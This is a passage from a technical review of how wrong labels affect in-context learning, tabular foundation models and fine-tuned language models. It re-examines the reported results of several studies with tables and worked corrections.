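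The mathematics of regression suggests why. If the context inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the noisy labels form a list y, the best estimate of the hidden weights is

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. With σ = 0, this is ordinary least squares, which follows the labels as closely as it can. A larger σ pulls the estimate towards zero and limits the effect of errors in the labels. Cheng and colleagues note that noisy regression resembles this kind of damped least squares. A model trained on clean labels has no reason to learn any damping, while one trained on noisy labels does.

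The formula also shows why the damping does little harm when the context is clean. With 100 examples, XᵀX is roughly 100 times the identity matrix, so adding 1 to its diagonal changes the estimate by about 1%. The damping matters most when there are about as many examples as hidden weights. In the experiments, ordinary least squares made large errors near 20 examples, while the transformer kept improving.

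In a comparison of networks with 12, 6 and 3 layers, noisy training gave the smaller networks less of an advantage under heavy noise. In the 3-layer network, training with a lot of noise also clearly worsened predictions from clean contexts.

Cheng and colleagues probably had noise in the training targets as well. Their training sequences consist entirely of examples with noisy labels and have no separate clean query. For squared error, this shouldn't matter much. If m is the model's prediction, y the correct label and ε an independent error that averages zero, then

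E[(m − (y + ε))²] = E[(m − y)²] + σ².

The noise adds the same σ² to the expected loss of every model, so it doesn't change which model is best. The benefit at inference would then come from the noise in the training contexts.

These results suggest trying GEOM with noisy contexts in both training and testing. It might learn to average over more examples, which would help most on the harder datasets. But classification with completely wrong labels is a different problem from regression with slightly inaccurate ones, so the benefit is uncertain.

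### When the query label is wrong too

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, compared noise in the context alone with noise in both the context and the query. Their tasks have two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The inputs of one class scatter around a point μ and those of the other around −μ. Each task has a new μ, and its distance from the origin, R, determines how well separated the classes are.

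The paper's main model is much simpler than a full transformer. It multiplies each context input by its label and averages the results to estimate μ. It then compares this estimate with the query using a matrix W, the only part that training changes. Training penalises only errors on the query.

A correct context label contributes μ to the average, and a wrong one contributes −μ. If a share τ of the labels is wrong, the average is about (1 − 2τ)μ. It shrinks to about 0.6μ when 20% of the labels are wrong and 0.2μ when 40% are, but still points in the same direction as μ.

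The researchers report 100% accuracy on clean queries at both noise rates when only the context labels were noisy, in tasks with 500-dimensional inputs and 20 context examples. They conclude that the model can fit wrong labels in its context and still classify new inputs correctly, which is known as benign overfitting.

The result at 40% noise can't be accuracy on contexts with 40% wrong labels, because even a perfect method would get at most 81% of those queries right. μ and −μ are equally likely beforehand, so only the labels can show which class is which. The researchers flipped each label independently, so about 13% of such contexts would have more wrong labels than correct ones, and another 12% would have ten of each.

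The most likely explanation is that the validation contexts were clean and only the training contexts were noisy. This is consistent with accuracy on the training tasks, which never reached 100% at that noise rate. The experiment would then be close to GEOM's training condition, with noisy contexts and correct targets in training and clean contexts at inference. Its result would also agree with GEOM's, since noise of this kind did little harm in both. But at 20% noise, the best possible accuracy on noisy contexts is about 99.8%, so the reported figure isn't enough to determine whether the validation contexts were clean.

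When the query labels were noisy as well, the highest accuracy at 20% noise fell to 80%. This is the score a model would get by predicting every true label, because accuracy is measured against the query labels, and 20% of them are wrong.

If the errors in the scoring labels are independent of the model's answers, the true accuracy is

(measured accuracy − τ)/(1 − 2τ).

The table applies this correction to the results of Chandrupatla and colleagues with noise in both places.

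| Noise rate | Input dimensions | Class separation R | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 8.97 | 80% | 100% |
| 20% | 1,500 | 1.35 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 30% | 500 | 6.45 | 68% | 95% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 7.94 | 63% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 8.97 | 63% | 82.5% |

In the second row, the classes overlap so much that the model only guesses. The result for 500 dimensions at 30% noise is close to the best achievable, because contexts with too many wrong labels would limit true accuracy to about 97%.

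The last two rows show a real loss. Wrong targets may have caused it by distorting W, which has a million entries at 1,000 dimensions and 2.25 million at 1,500. But the contexts were noisy too, and the context-only results at 1,000 dimensions are for 20% noise, not 30%. Isolating the effect of wrong targets would require a run with wrong training targets but clean contexts and scoring labels.

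## The same wrong labels used for fitting or shown as examples

Researchers can fine-tune a model on examples with wrong labels, put the same examples in its context instead, and compare the damage. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT2-Large, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, language models with between 774 million and 6.7 billion weights.

The researchers used six text datasets. Three have two classes: two sets of film reviews and one of sentence pairs in which the first sentence either implies the second or doesn't. The other three cover implication (three classes), news topics (four) and question types (six). For each dataset, they took 16 examples and made 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels wrong with symmetric noise. They then either fine-tuned the model on these examples or put them in its context, and ran each experiment five times.

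The score is macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right and the share of the class's members that the model finds. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over the six datasets, with the slope of the fitted line.

| Model | Use of the 16 examples | 0% wrong | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Slope |
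|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 28.9 | −0.174 |
| GPT2-Large | Context | 37.9 | 36.4 | 32.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | −0.094 |
| GPT2-XL | Fine-tuning | 45.6 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 28.0 | −0.165 |
| GPT2-XL | Context | 40.0 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 33.5 | 33.5 | −0.080 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 44.8 | 41.2 | 36.8 | 30.5 | 25.4 | −0.198 |
| GPT-J | Context | 47.3 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 | −0.187 |

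A slope of −0.174 means the line drops 17.4 points as the labels go from all correct to all wrong. Fine-tuning has the steeper slope in every model, so Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is less sensitive to wrong labels. They suggest that fine-tuning amplifies the errors by building them into the weights, and encourage people with access to large models to use in-context learning instead.

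### Is in-context learning really less sensitive?

As the share of wrong labels grew, GPT2-Large's score fell more slowly with in-context learning than with fine-tuning. But in-context learning scored nine points lower with clean labels and matched fine-tuning only when every label was wrong. Fine-tuning was therefore the better choice for this model at any realistic noise rate.

The result also depends on the number of classes. Wang and colleagues give separate averages for the two-class datasets and the rest. Fitting the same kind of line to each group produces these slopes:

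| Model | Two classes, fine-tuning | Two classes, context | Three to six classes, fine-tuning | Three to six classes, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| GPT2-XL | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.28 | −0.11 |
| GPT-J | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.32 | −0.21 |

On the two-class datasets, in-context learning was more than twice as sensitive to wrong labels as fine-tuning in two models and equally sensitive in the third. The overall conclusion therefore depends on three datasets, one of which has only 56 test examples.

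The two-class scores are weak evidence because they are close to chance. When both classes are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50%, and always giving the same answer gives 33%. With clean labels, the models scored 47 to 52% after fine-tuning and 46 to 54% in context. They had learned so little from 16 correct labels that wrong ones could do little harm. A model that got 90% right with clean labels and followed its examples faithfully would get about 10% right with every label swapped, whereas the lowest average here was 38%.

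The other three datasets have more classes, and guessing would score about 25% on average if the classes in each were equally common. GPT2-Large scored only 22% with clean examples in its context, so its nearly flat line suggests that it hadn't learned the tasks. After fine-tuning it reached 43%, which left more room for its accuracy to fall.

Extreme noise rates also strongly influence the slopes. When symmetric noise exceeds 67% with three classes, 75% with four or 83% with six, a method that learns well from its labels should do worse than guessing. Fine-tuned GPT-J did so on these datasets, falling to 12% accuracy when all the labels were wrong, which makes its slope steeper. Up to a noise rate of 50%, GPT-J lost 8 points on all six datasets after fine-tuning and 11 in context, the reverse of the order suggested by the slopes. The two GPT-2 models still lost roughly two to three times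 as much after fine-tuning as in context.

Even over the full range, GPT-J's two slopes differ by only about one point, and the averages they are calculated from have standard deviations of 8 to 15 points. So the experiment doesn't establish a difference for the largest model.

GPT-J was about twice as sensitive to wrong labels in context as the smaller models, and it also scored best with clean examples. Greater use of the labels could explain both results. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. They gave each model five film reviews and varied how many had wrong labels. Attention to the labels changed more in GPT-J than in the smaller models, which they take as a sign that larger models can tell correct labels from wrong ones. But the evidence is weak, because attention rose and then fell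 as the number of wrong labels grew.

### Why the image model gave the opposite result

GEOM, the meta-trained image model, lost about 22 points when 48% of its context labels were wrong at inference, but only about six when the same share was wrong during meta-training. "Noise in training" means something different here than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

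| Experiment | Wrong labels in training | Wrong labels at inference |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Targets for the task in the test | Context for the task in the test |
| Braccaioli and colleagues | Context for many other tasks, with targets that seem to be correct | Context for the task in the test |

A language model fine-tuned on 16 labels, half of them wrong, gets no other labels for the task. GEOM, by contrast, receives 25 new, correct labels for the test classes after noisy meta-training. The wrong labels in meta-training were for different classes, so they could only affect how well GEOM learned to use a context. In GEOM's other condition, the wrong labels are in the context itself, and the model has no other labels from which to infer what "3" means in the current task.

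Both results therefore fit the rule that wrong labels do the most harm when they are for the task being tested. In Braccaioli and colleagues' experiment, only the wrong labels at inference were for that task. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the wrong labels were for the tested task in both conditions, and the gap between the conditions nearly disappeared in the largest model.

Wrong targets may also do more harm in training than wrong context labels. When Chandrupatla and colleagues trained a simple model with noise only in the context labels, training was slower for inputs with more dimensions but still succeeded. Accuracy fell when the targets were noisy too.

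The label names also matter, because GPT-J can partly rely on the ordinary meaning of "positive", while GEOM's labels are numbers with no such meaning.

A direct test would be to fine-tune GEOM on 25 examples, some of them mislabeled, and compare the result with GEOM given the same examples in context. Fine-tuning would probably do badly too, because five examples per class leave few correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

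### Whole tables as context

Banks and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. Analysts usually fit a new model to each table, often a large set of decision trees. TabPFN and TabICLv2 are instead transformers that learn from huge numbers of synthetic tables and then keep their weights fixed. Given a new table, they take all its labelled rows as context and predict the labels of the remaining rows.

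Papers on models like TabPFN still call the labelled rows the "training set", but a wrong label in those rows is inference-time noise for TabPFN and training-time noise for a decision tree. Any test that gives both models the same noisy table therefore compares the two kinds of noise, although differences between the models themselves complicate the comparison.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, ran such a test on simulated data with two classes and five features. They flipped 10 to 40% of the training labels, scored predictions on 10,000 correctly labelled rows, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With 30% of the labels wrong, TabPFN needed at least 5,000 labelled rows to come close to the Bayes classifier (the best possible one), compared with about 2,000 when the labels were clean.

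One of the fitted methods in the comparison, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), had trouble even though the noise was symmetric and well below the 50% threshold. LDA assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. It estimates each cloud's centre from the labelled rows and draws a straight boundary between the clouds. In one of the simulations, the classes do have this shape, with centres at 1.5 and −1.5 on the first feature. The class centred at 1.5 contains 90% of the rows, and the best boundary is at −0.73.

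If 30% of the labels are wrong, 27 of every 34 rows labelled as the rare class actually belong to the common one. The apparent class centres move to 1.36 and 0.88, and LDA puts its boundary at −1.30. It then misses 42% of the rare class instead of 22%, however many rows it is fitted to. The noisy labels still contain enough information to find the right boundary, but LDA doesn't find it because its assumption about the shape of the classes no longer holds.

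The other fitted method, k-nearest neighbours, makes no such assumption. It takes a vote among the labelled rows most similar to the query, so errors can cancel out. It was more robust than LDA in some settings but generally less robust than TabPFN.

On small training sets, TabPFN did much worse at 40% noise than at 30%. For rows that clearly belong to one of two classes, the correct label leads the wrong one by 40 percentage points at 30% noise but by only 20 at 40% noise, and detecting the smaller lead takes roughly four times as many labels.

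This also helps explain why noise at inference hurt GEOM so much more than TabPFN. Both models take labels as context, but GEOM had five per class and TabPFN had thousands.

TabPFN's pretraining may have prepared it for some noise, as training on noisy contexts did for Cheng and colleagues' regression models. Its developers haven't released the roughly 130 million synthetic tables used for pretraining, so outsiders can't check. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found a type of regression problem on which TabPFN did much worse than an ordinary fitted model, and more data didn't help. They suspect that such problems were rare in pretraining. Kinds of label noise that were rare in pretraining could conceivably cause the same difficulty.

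### A score that noise hardly changes

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN 6,000 synthetic rows with 16 features, only two of which were informative. With up to 35% of the labels flipped, they found no loss in ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive row higher than a random negative one.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. With 35% symmetric noise, a row with a 0.9 probability of being positive has a 0.62 probability of a positive label, and 0.2 becomes 0.41. The probabilities move closer together but stay in the same order. A model that estimated these noisy probabilities perfectly would therefore have the same ROC-AUC as one that estimated the true ones, although its probabilities would be much too close to 0.5.

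The labels used for scoring must have been clean, or nearly so. If 35% of them had also been wrong and the classes were equally common, an ROC-AUC of 0.97 would have dropped to about 0.64. But with two informative features and thousands of rows, many fitted classifiers might have scored just as well, and this test didn't include any.

Hu and Ghelichi also suggest that TabPFN gives less weight to unreliable labels. Their evidence is a change in its attention when 35% of the labels are wrong. However, their attention maps average over all the rows, so they can't show whether TabPFN identified the rows with wrong labels.

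### Tests on real data

*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduced the model of that name, compares methods on six real two-class datasets. The researchers chose datasets on which existing methods already did very well, which suggests that the original labels were fairly clean. They then replaced up to half the training labels with random ones and ran the test five times. TabICLv2 and a version of TabPFN tended to lose less ROC-AUC than the tree-based methods.

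With two equally common classes, assigning random labels to 50% of the examples makes only about 25% of the labels wrong, so the test didn't reach the noise rates at which TabPFN struggled on small simulated datasets.

For CatBoost, one of the tree-based methods, the researchers held back parts of the training data to decide when to stop fitting, a step TabICLv2 doesn't need. Those parts presumably contained random labels too, so the noise could affect the stopping point as well as the trees.

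*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) extends the comparison to images, text and sound. Existing networks turned each item into a list of numbers, and TabPFN and several classical classifiers then classified the items from these lists. Each task had ten classes. As the share of wrong training labels rose from 0 to 10 and then 20%, TabPFN won a growing share of the comparisons. At 20%, with the full lists, it won 53 to 80% of comparisons, except with the fewest training examples.

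A win rate measures how often one method beats another, but not by how much, so TabPFN's accuracy may have dropped considerably while that of the classical classifiers dropped slightly more.

### What happens if the labels are shuffled

A model that withstands some wrong labels may be averaging over its context labels or ignoring them. Shuffling the labels distinguishes between the two because it keeps the number of labels in each class the same but breaks the link between labels and rows.

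Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten datasets, with five runs each, in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. TabPFN's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 49.7% and TabICLv2's from 89.1% to 50.2%. Always guessing the most common class gives about 50% across the paper's full set of 49 datasets. These models evidently depend almost completely on the labels, unlike the language models that Min and colleagues tested, which often did nearly as well with random labels.

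Biloš and colleagues also worked out simple rules that reproduce most of the models' predictions. TabPFN's predictions resemble a weighted vote. If αᵢ is the query's attention to labelled row i in one of the later layers, the predicted probability of class c is roughly the sum of αᵢ over all rows with label c. When they gave every row the same weight in that layer, accuracy fell to 48.8%.

TabICLv2's predictions resemble a comparison of averages. The model turns each row into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists over all rows with the same label, then assigning each query to the label with the closest average, gives 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Averages over many rows should change little if a few randomly chosen labels are wrong.

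TabPFN's vote relies mainly on a few rows, so its robustness in the simulations is more surprising. It might spread its attention over more rows when the labels are noisy, but this is a guess, because Biloš and colleagues measured the voting rule on tables with their original labels.

The rules suggest that wrong labels in certain rows should be especially harmful. To test this, the researchers flipped the labels of the most central 15% of the context rows, those closest to many others. Across 24 datasets, TabPFN lost 3.7 points of accuracy and TabICLv2 lost 3.3. Both lost considerably more than a small neural network fitted to the same wrong labels. When the wrong labels were near the boundary between classes, TabPFN lost only 1.7 points and TabICLv2 1.2, and the fitted network lost at least as much as they did.

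The type of noise can therefore change which method does better. The result for boundary errors is probably more relevant in practice, because people tend to mislabel ambiguous cases, whereas mislabeling the central rows was a deliberate attack on how these models work.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of giving a model labels as context instead of fitting it to them, because TabPFN also differs from a decision tree in design and has learned from millions of other tables. Wang and colleagues avoided these differences by using the same network both ways. A similar test for tables would compare TabPFN fine-tuned on a noisy table with TabPFN given that table as context.

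### Methods that do both

Some newer methods put the examples in the context and then optimise on them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, start from the vectors that a language model computes when it processes its context, known as keys and values. The model's weights stay fixed, but training adjusts these vectors so that they lead to the right labels for the examples. If Θ stands for all the vectors, the method, CT-KV, minimises

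−Σ log P(yᵢ | Θ₋ᵢ, xᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i, and Θ₋ᵢ leaves out the vectors that come from that example. Without this omission, the model could simply copy the answer from its context.

In CT-KV, a wrong label affects the starting vectors, as in ordinary in-context learning, and is also a target during the optimisation. One might expect this double use to make the damage worse.

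Lu and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on 26 language tasks and with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They replaced correct answers in the examples with wrong options and compared CT-KV with in-context learning and with prefix tuning, which also optimises a set of vectors but doesn't start from the examples. CT-KV scored highest on both benchmarks at noise rates up to 75%.

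That doesn't make it the least sensitive method, because it also started highest. With 16 clean examples, it scored 44.2% on the language tasks, compared with 42.0% for prefix tuning and 35.6% for in-context learning. GPT-2 scored 34.9% with no examples, so in-context learning gained only 0.7 points from the clean examples, which left little for wrong labels to take away.

MMLU questions have four options, so symmetric noise at 75% leaves no information in the labels about which answer is correct. CT-KV's lead at that noise level must come from something other than the labels, perhaps the format of the questions or a better use of what the model already knew.

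Leaving out each example's own vectors may help against noise, because the model then has to predict a wrong label from the other examples, most of which may contradict it. CT-KV also drops some vectors at random during training. On clean MMLU examples, removing both features lowered its score from 43.7% to 40.2%, below in-context learning's 41.2%. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison with wrong labels.

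*Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2025) presents COMPAS, a method in which a generator converts a block of examples into an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights. The generator is trained to make the model with the adapter give the same answers as the original model with the examples in its context. COMPAS combines several blocks by adding their adapters.

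With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 examples, this raised MMLU accuracy from 66.5% for in-context learning to 72.2%. The main experiments use clean examples, but the design suggests what wrong labels would do. Training also rewards adapters from which the model can reconstruct the original examples, and the model does so quite accurately. The adapter would therefore probably encode a wrong label too, and the error would affect every query until the user removed the adapter, much like a mistake in fine-tuning data. Adding several adapters might dilute the error, as a vote would.

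Evidence on larger language models is still thin. Lu and colleagues tested five models with 12 to 32 billion parameters on hard reasoning tasks, but only with clean examples. In-context learning outscored prefix tuning on all five models, for example by 63.1% to 56.4% on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Prefix tuning had scored higher with GPT-2, so in-context learning may no longer start at a disadvantage in larger models. Finding out whether it also loses less to wrong labels would require a test like Wang and colleagues' on models of this size.

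## Supervised fine-tuning on wrong labels, injected and real

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on only 16 examples, but most projects use thousands. With that many, a language model can often withstand a moderate share of random errors in its training targets. Errors made by people and automatic labelling rules do much more harm, sometimes at lower noise rates.

### Wrong targets in three language models

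*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B (half a billion) and Llama-2-7B (seven billion) on three tasks. The researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training targets:

- In sentiment classification of Yelp reviews, they swapped "positive" and "negative".
- In question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, they substituted the answer to some other question.
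- In translation from English to French, they substituted an unrelated French sentence.

They trained on 20,000 examples for translation and 10,000 for each of the other tasks, and kept all the test examples clean. The table shows accuracy for sentiment, F1 for answers and BLEU for translations. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with the correct text. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | Clean targets | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
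|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
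| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With 40% of the training labels wrong, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy was little better than guessing. The two larger models lost only about two points each on translation. The kind of error may explain part of the difference. A mislabeled positive review is always labeled negative, and vice versa, whereas the wrong translations are unrelated French sentences that are nearly all different, so no single one becomes common. But the substituted answers in question answering also differ from one another, and Qwen2 lost 18 points there.

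GPT-2 lost almost two thirds of its translation score, though it could hardly translate even after training on clean data. It also trained on the translation data for 30 epochs, compared with 3 for Qwen2 and 10 for Llama-2, so it had more opportunity to memorise wrong targets.

Llama-2 did better on sentiment with 30% of the labels wrong than with none, and better on questions with 40% wrong than with 30%. Repeating the sentiment test at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which change the order of the data and other random choices, gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Any single entry for Llama-2 in the table could therefore have been very different with another seed.

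The 27.2% score is below the roughly 50% that guessing gives in a two-class task, which may be partly because some answers were in the wrong form. The models write their answers as text, and Llama-2 scored only 1% before fine-tuning, presumably because it rarely replied with either label.

The wrong labels may not have been placed at random either. In an additional test on GPT-2, flipping a random 40% of the labels reduced sentiment accuracy to 82.3%. Flipping the labels of the most influential examples, those with the largest effect on the model, reduced it to 75.5%. GPT-2 also scored 75.5% in the main experiment, which suggests that the researchers used influential examples there too. If so, the table overstates the damage from random errors, by about seven points for GPT-2.

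### Typing errors, grammar errors and the layers that change

The researchers also corrupted the input texts while leaving the targets unchanged. They put typing errors into about 10% of the words in a text, or grammatical errors such as "the food were terrible" into about 15%. With 20 to 40% of the texts affected, no score fell by more than about two points, and Qwen2's score on questions rose by two or three. GPT-2 gained eight points on questions at the highest rate of typing errors, but this is so far from its other results that it may be a misprint. With 40% of the targets wrong, by contrast, the models lost an average of 21% of their clean scores.

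That difference is expected, because a review with a few misspelt words is still readable and still has the right label, whereas a flipped label trains the model to give the wrong answer.

To find where in the network the damage occurs, the researchers compared each layer of models trained on clean data with the same layer of models trained on noisy data. They used linear CKA, which is 1 if two models arrange the same test examples in the same way relative to one another. Clean models trained with different random seeds never scored below 0.89 against each other, and the researchers contrasted this with values between 0.11 and 0.42 under noise. Early layers generally stayed similar, and attention changed little. Later layers, which hold most of the information about the task, changed most.

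The researchers conclude that wrong labels mainly affect the task-specific layers. That may be right, but each layer works on the output of the one before it, and small early changes can grow through the network, so a large difference in the last layers doesn't prove that the model stores the wrong labels there.

The internal changes also occurred in test examples where the model's answer stayed the same. For Qwen2 on the sentiment task at 40% noise, last-layer similarity was 0.61 for these examples and 0.26 for those where the answer changed. Accuracy alone therefore does not capture some of the effect of wrong labels.

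### Irrelevant answers and false ones

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, studied models that answer questions in full sentences. They fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions, after altering 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers. For answers with wrong content, they used only the 12 models already trained to follow instructions.

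An "irrelevant" answer came from a different question, while a "counterfactual" answer had the right form but false content, such as listing Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino as the three largest countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these answers, and another Gemini model graded the fine-tuned models' answers to 2,018 new questions. Its accuracy grades on these two kinds of answer matched human grades at least about 98% of the time.

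As the share of irrelevant answers grew, average accuracy declined gradually from about 80% and reached zero only when every training answer was irrelevant. The similarity between the models' answers and the correct ones stayed high with 75% irrelevant answers, then collapsed at 100%. This is probably because irrelevant answers share no pattern that would help a model answer a new question, so even when they make up three quarters of the data, the model can still learn how answers relate to questions from the remaining quarter.

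Counterfactual answers follow a rule that a model can apply to new questions, which is to keep the form and contradict the facts. Many models learned this rule when only a quarter of the training answers were false. The share of counterfactual answers in their output levelled off at about 70%, and accuracy stayed near 25% even at high levels of contamination. Theory predicts more harm from errors in one direction than from scattered ones, but it doesn't explain why many models learned the rule when three quarters of the training answers were still true.

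Larger models generally learned the false pattern more readily, especially in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Phi-4 Mini, the most accurate model before fine-tuning at 96.6%, suffered the largest drop. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". Starting accuracy explains part of it, because the smallest Gemma model started at 42.1% and had much less accuracy to lose, but it doesn't explain the larger share of answers that fit the false pattern. Perhaps a model must be able to produce the right answer before it can reliably give the opposite.

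The experiment includes no models above four billion parameters, so it can't show whether the trend continues in larger ones. It also measures the drop in performance only against the original models, not against models fine-tuned on the clean version of the dataset. Some of the drop could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the wrong answers.

### Training fewer weights

Many developers no longer update all of a model's weights. The most popular alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

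W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8 or 32. Other methods insert small trainable layers called adapters, train only the constants that a network adds at each layer (BitFit), or train extra vectors that accompany the input (prompt tuning).

A model with fewer weights to adjust might be unable to memorise individual wrong labels. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves a version of this for LoRA, whose rank-r correction BA has r(d + k − r) independent values. Once the number of training examples exceeds a certain multiple of that count, LoRA can't fit every possible assignment of labels. Lowering the rank reduces the capacity to memorise wrong labels, but also the capacity to learn the task.

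In practice, the limit can be too high to matter. Llama-2's main attention matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, and its sentiment experiment used rank 32. A single matrix then has

32 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 32) = 261,120

independent values, and LoRA adjusted seven matrices in each of 32 layers. There were only 10,000 labels to memorise. The paper also proves that LoRA learns clean patterns first and wrong labels later, which may be more relevant than the limit on capacity.

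Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) tested the idea on BERT in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*. Their datasets were SST-5 (film reviews in five classes) and BANKING77 (bank customers' questions in 77 classes). The table shows the best accuracy during training and the average accuracy over the last few epochs, in per cent.

| Dataset and noise in the targets | Method | Best accuracy | Average late in training |
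|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | All weights | 47.9 | 35.5 |
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | Adapters | 47.2 | 38.1 |
| SST-5, 60% symmetric | LoRA | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | All weights | 78.2 | 58.5 |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | Adapters | 80.9 | 67.1 |
| BANKING77, 60% symmetric | LoRA | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | All weights | 66.9 | 54.6 |
| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | Adapters | 65.3 | 56.2 |
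| BANKING77, 40% asymmetric | LoRA | 64.5 | 61.8 |

Late in training, LoRA was 7 to 19 points more accurate than full fine-tuning. Their peak accuracies were much closer, and full fine-tuning's was higher under asymmetric noise, which favours some wrong classes over others. So LoRA mainly helps when training runs too long. Adapters gave less protection, so training only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee robustness.

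The GPT-2 results fit this explanation. After only three passes through the sentiment data with 40% of the labels wrong, LoRA reached 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%.

With LoRA and similar methods, however, Kim and colleagues found that wrong labels interfered with learning from the correct ones. On SST-5 with 60% noise, the loss on correctly labelled training examples stayed well above where it was when the model trained only on clean data.

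### Random errors and rule-based errors in BERT

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT on 108,000 news articles from AG-News, a dataset with four topics. When 70% of the labels were randomly changed to wrong ones, test accuracy fell by only about 10%. Within each topic, the correct label was still about seven percentage points more common than each of the three wrong ones, which is enough for the model to learn the topics from so many articles.

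The researchers used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. Their validation labels were as noisy as the training labels, so this protection didn't require clean data.

BERT did much worse on news headlines in Hausa, a West African language. Automatic rules had labeled the training headlines, for example by assigning a text to "Africa" if it contained the name of an African country or capital, and about 50% of the labels were wrong. In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) found that average accuracy over five runs dropped from 82.7% with clean labels to 47.0%. On a similar dataset in Yorùbá with 33% of the labels wrong, it dropped from 76.2% to 64.7%.

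These mistakes are feature-dependent, since a rule makes the same mistake whenever the same words appear, so BERT can learn the rule together with its mistakes. The training losses support this explanation. With random errors in AG-News, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than correct ones when training stopped. The losses overlapped much more when the errors were rule-based, which suggests that BERT was fitting correct and wrong labels at similar speeds.

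However, the Hausa dataset has only 2,045 training texts, about one-fiftieth as many as AG-News, and neither study tested random errors on it. Some of the difference could be due to the smaller dataset or the language.

Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021) made a better-controlled comparison of both kinds of error in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on AG-News, where it scored 92.5% with clean labels. Random errors in 20% of the labels reduced its accuracy to 91.3%. Errors confined to articles that mentioned the news agencies AP or Reuters reduced it to 75.7%, at a noise rate of 18.6%. That loss was almost as large as the noise rate, so the errors hardly averaged out.

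This is an extreme pattern, and human disagreement can be milder. Agro and Aldarmaki also replaced correct labels with ones based on the choices of real annotators. The table shows BERT's average accuracy on two tasks. In TweetNLP, the model identifies the part of speech of words in tweets. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Training examples | Clean labels | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
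|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetNLP | 11,565 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| SNLI | 363,043 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 82.0 |

At 10% noise, performance fell by nine points on TweetNLP and barely at all on SNLI. SNLI has far more examples, and Agro and Aldarmaki point out that many of its sentence pairs are ambiguous enough that either label could fit, so some of its "wrong" labels may be defensible. Knowing that label errors are human-like therefore isn't enough to predict how much damage they will do.

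### Sellers' mistakes in an online shop

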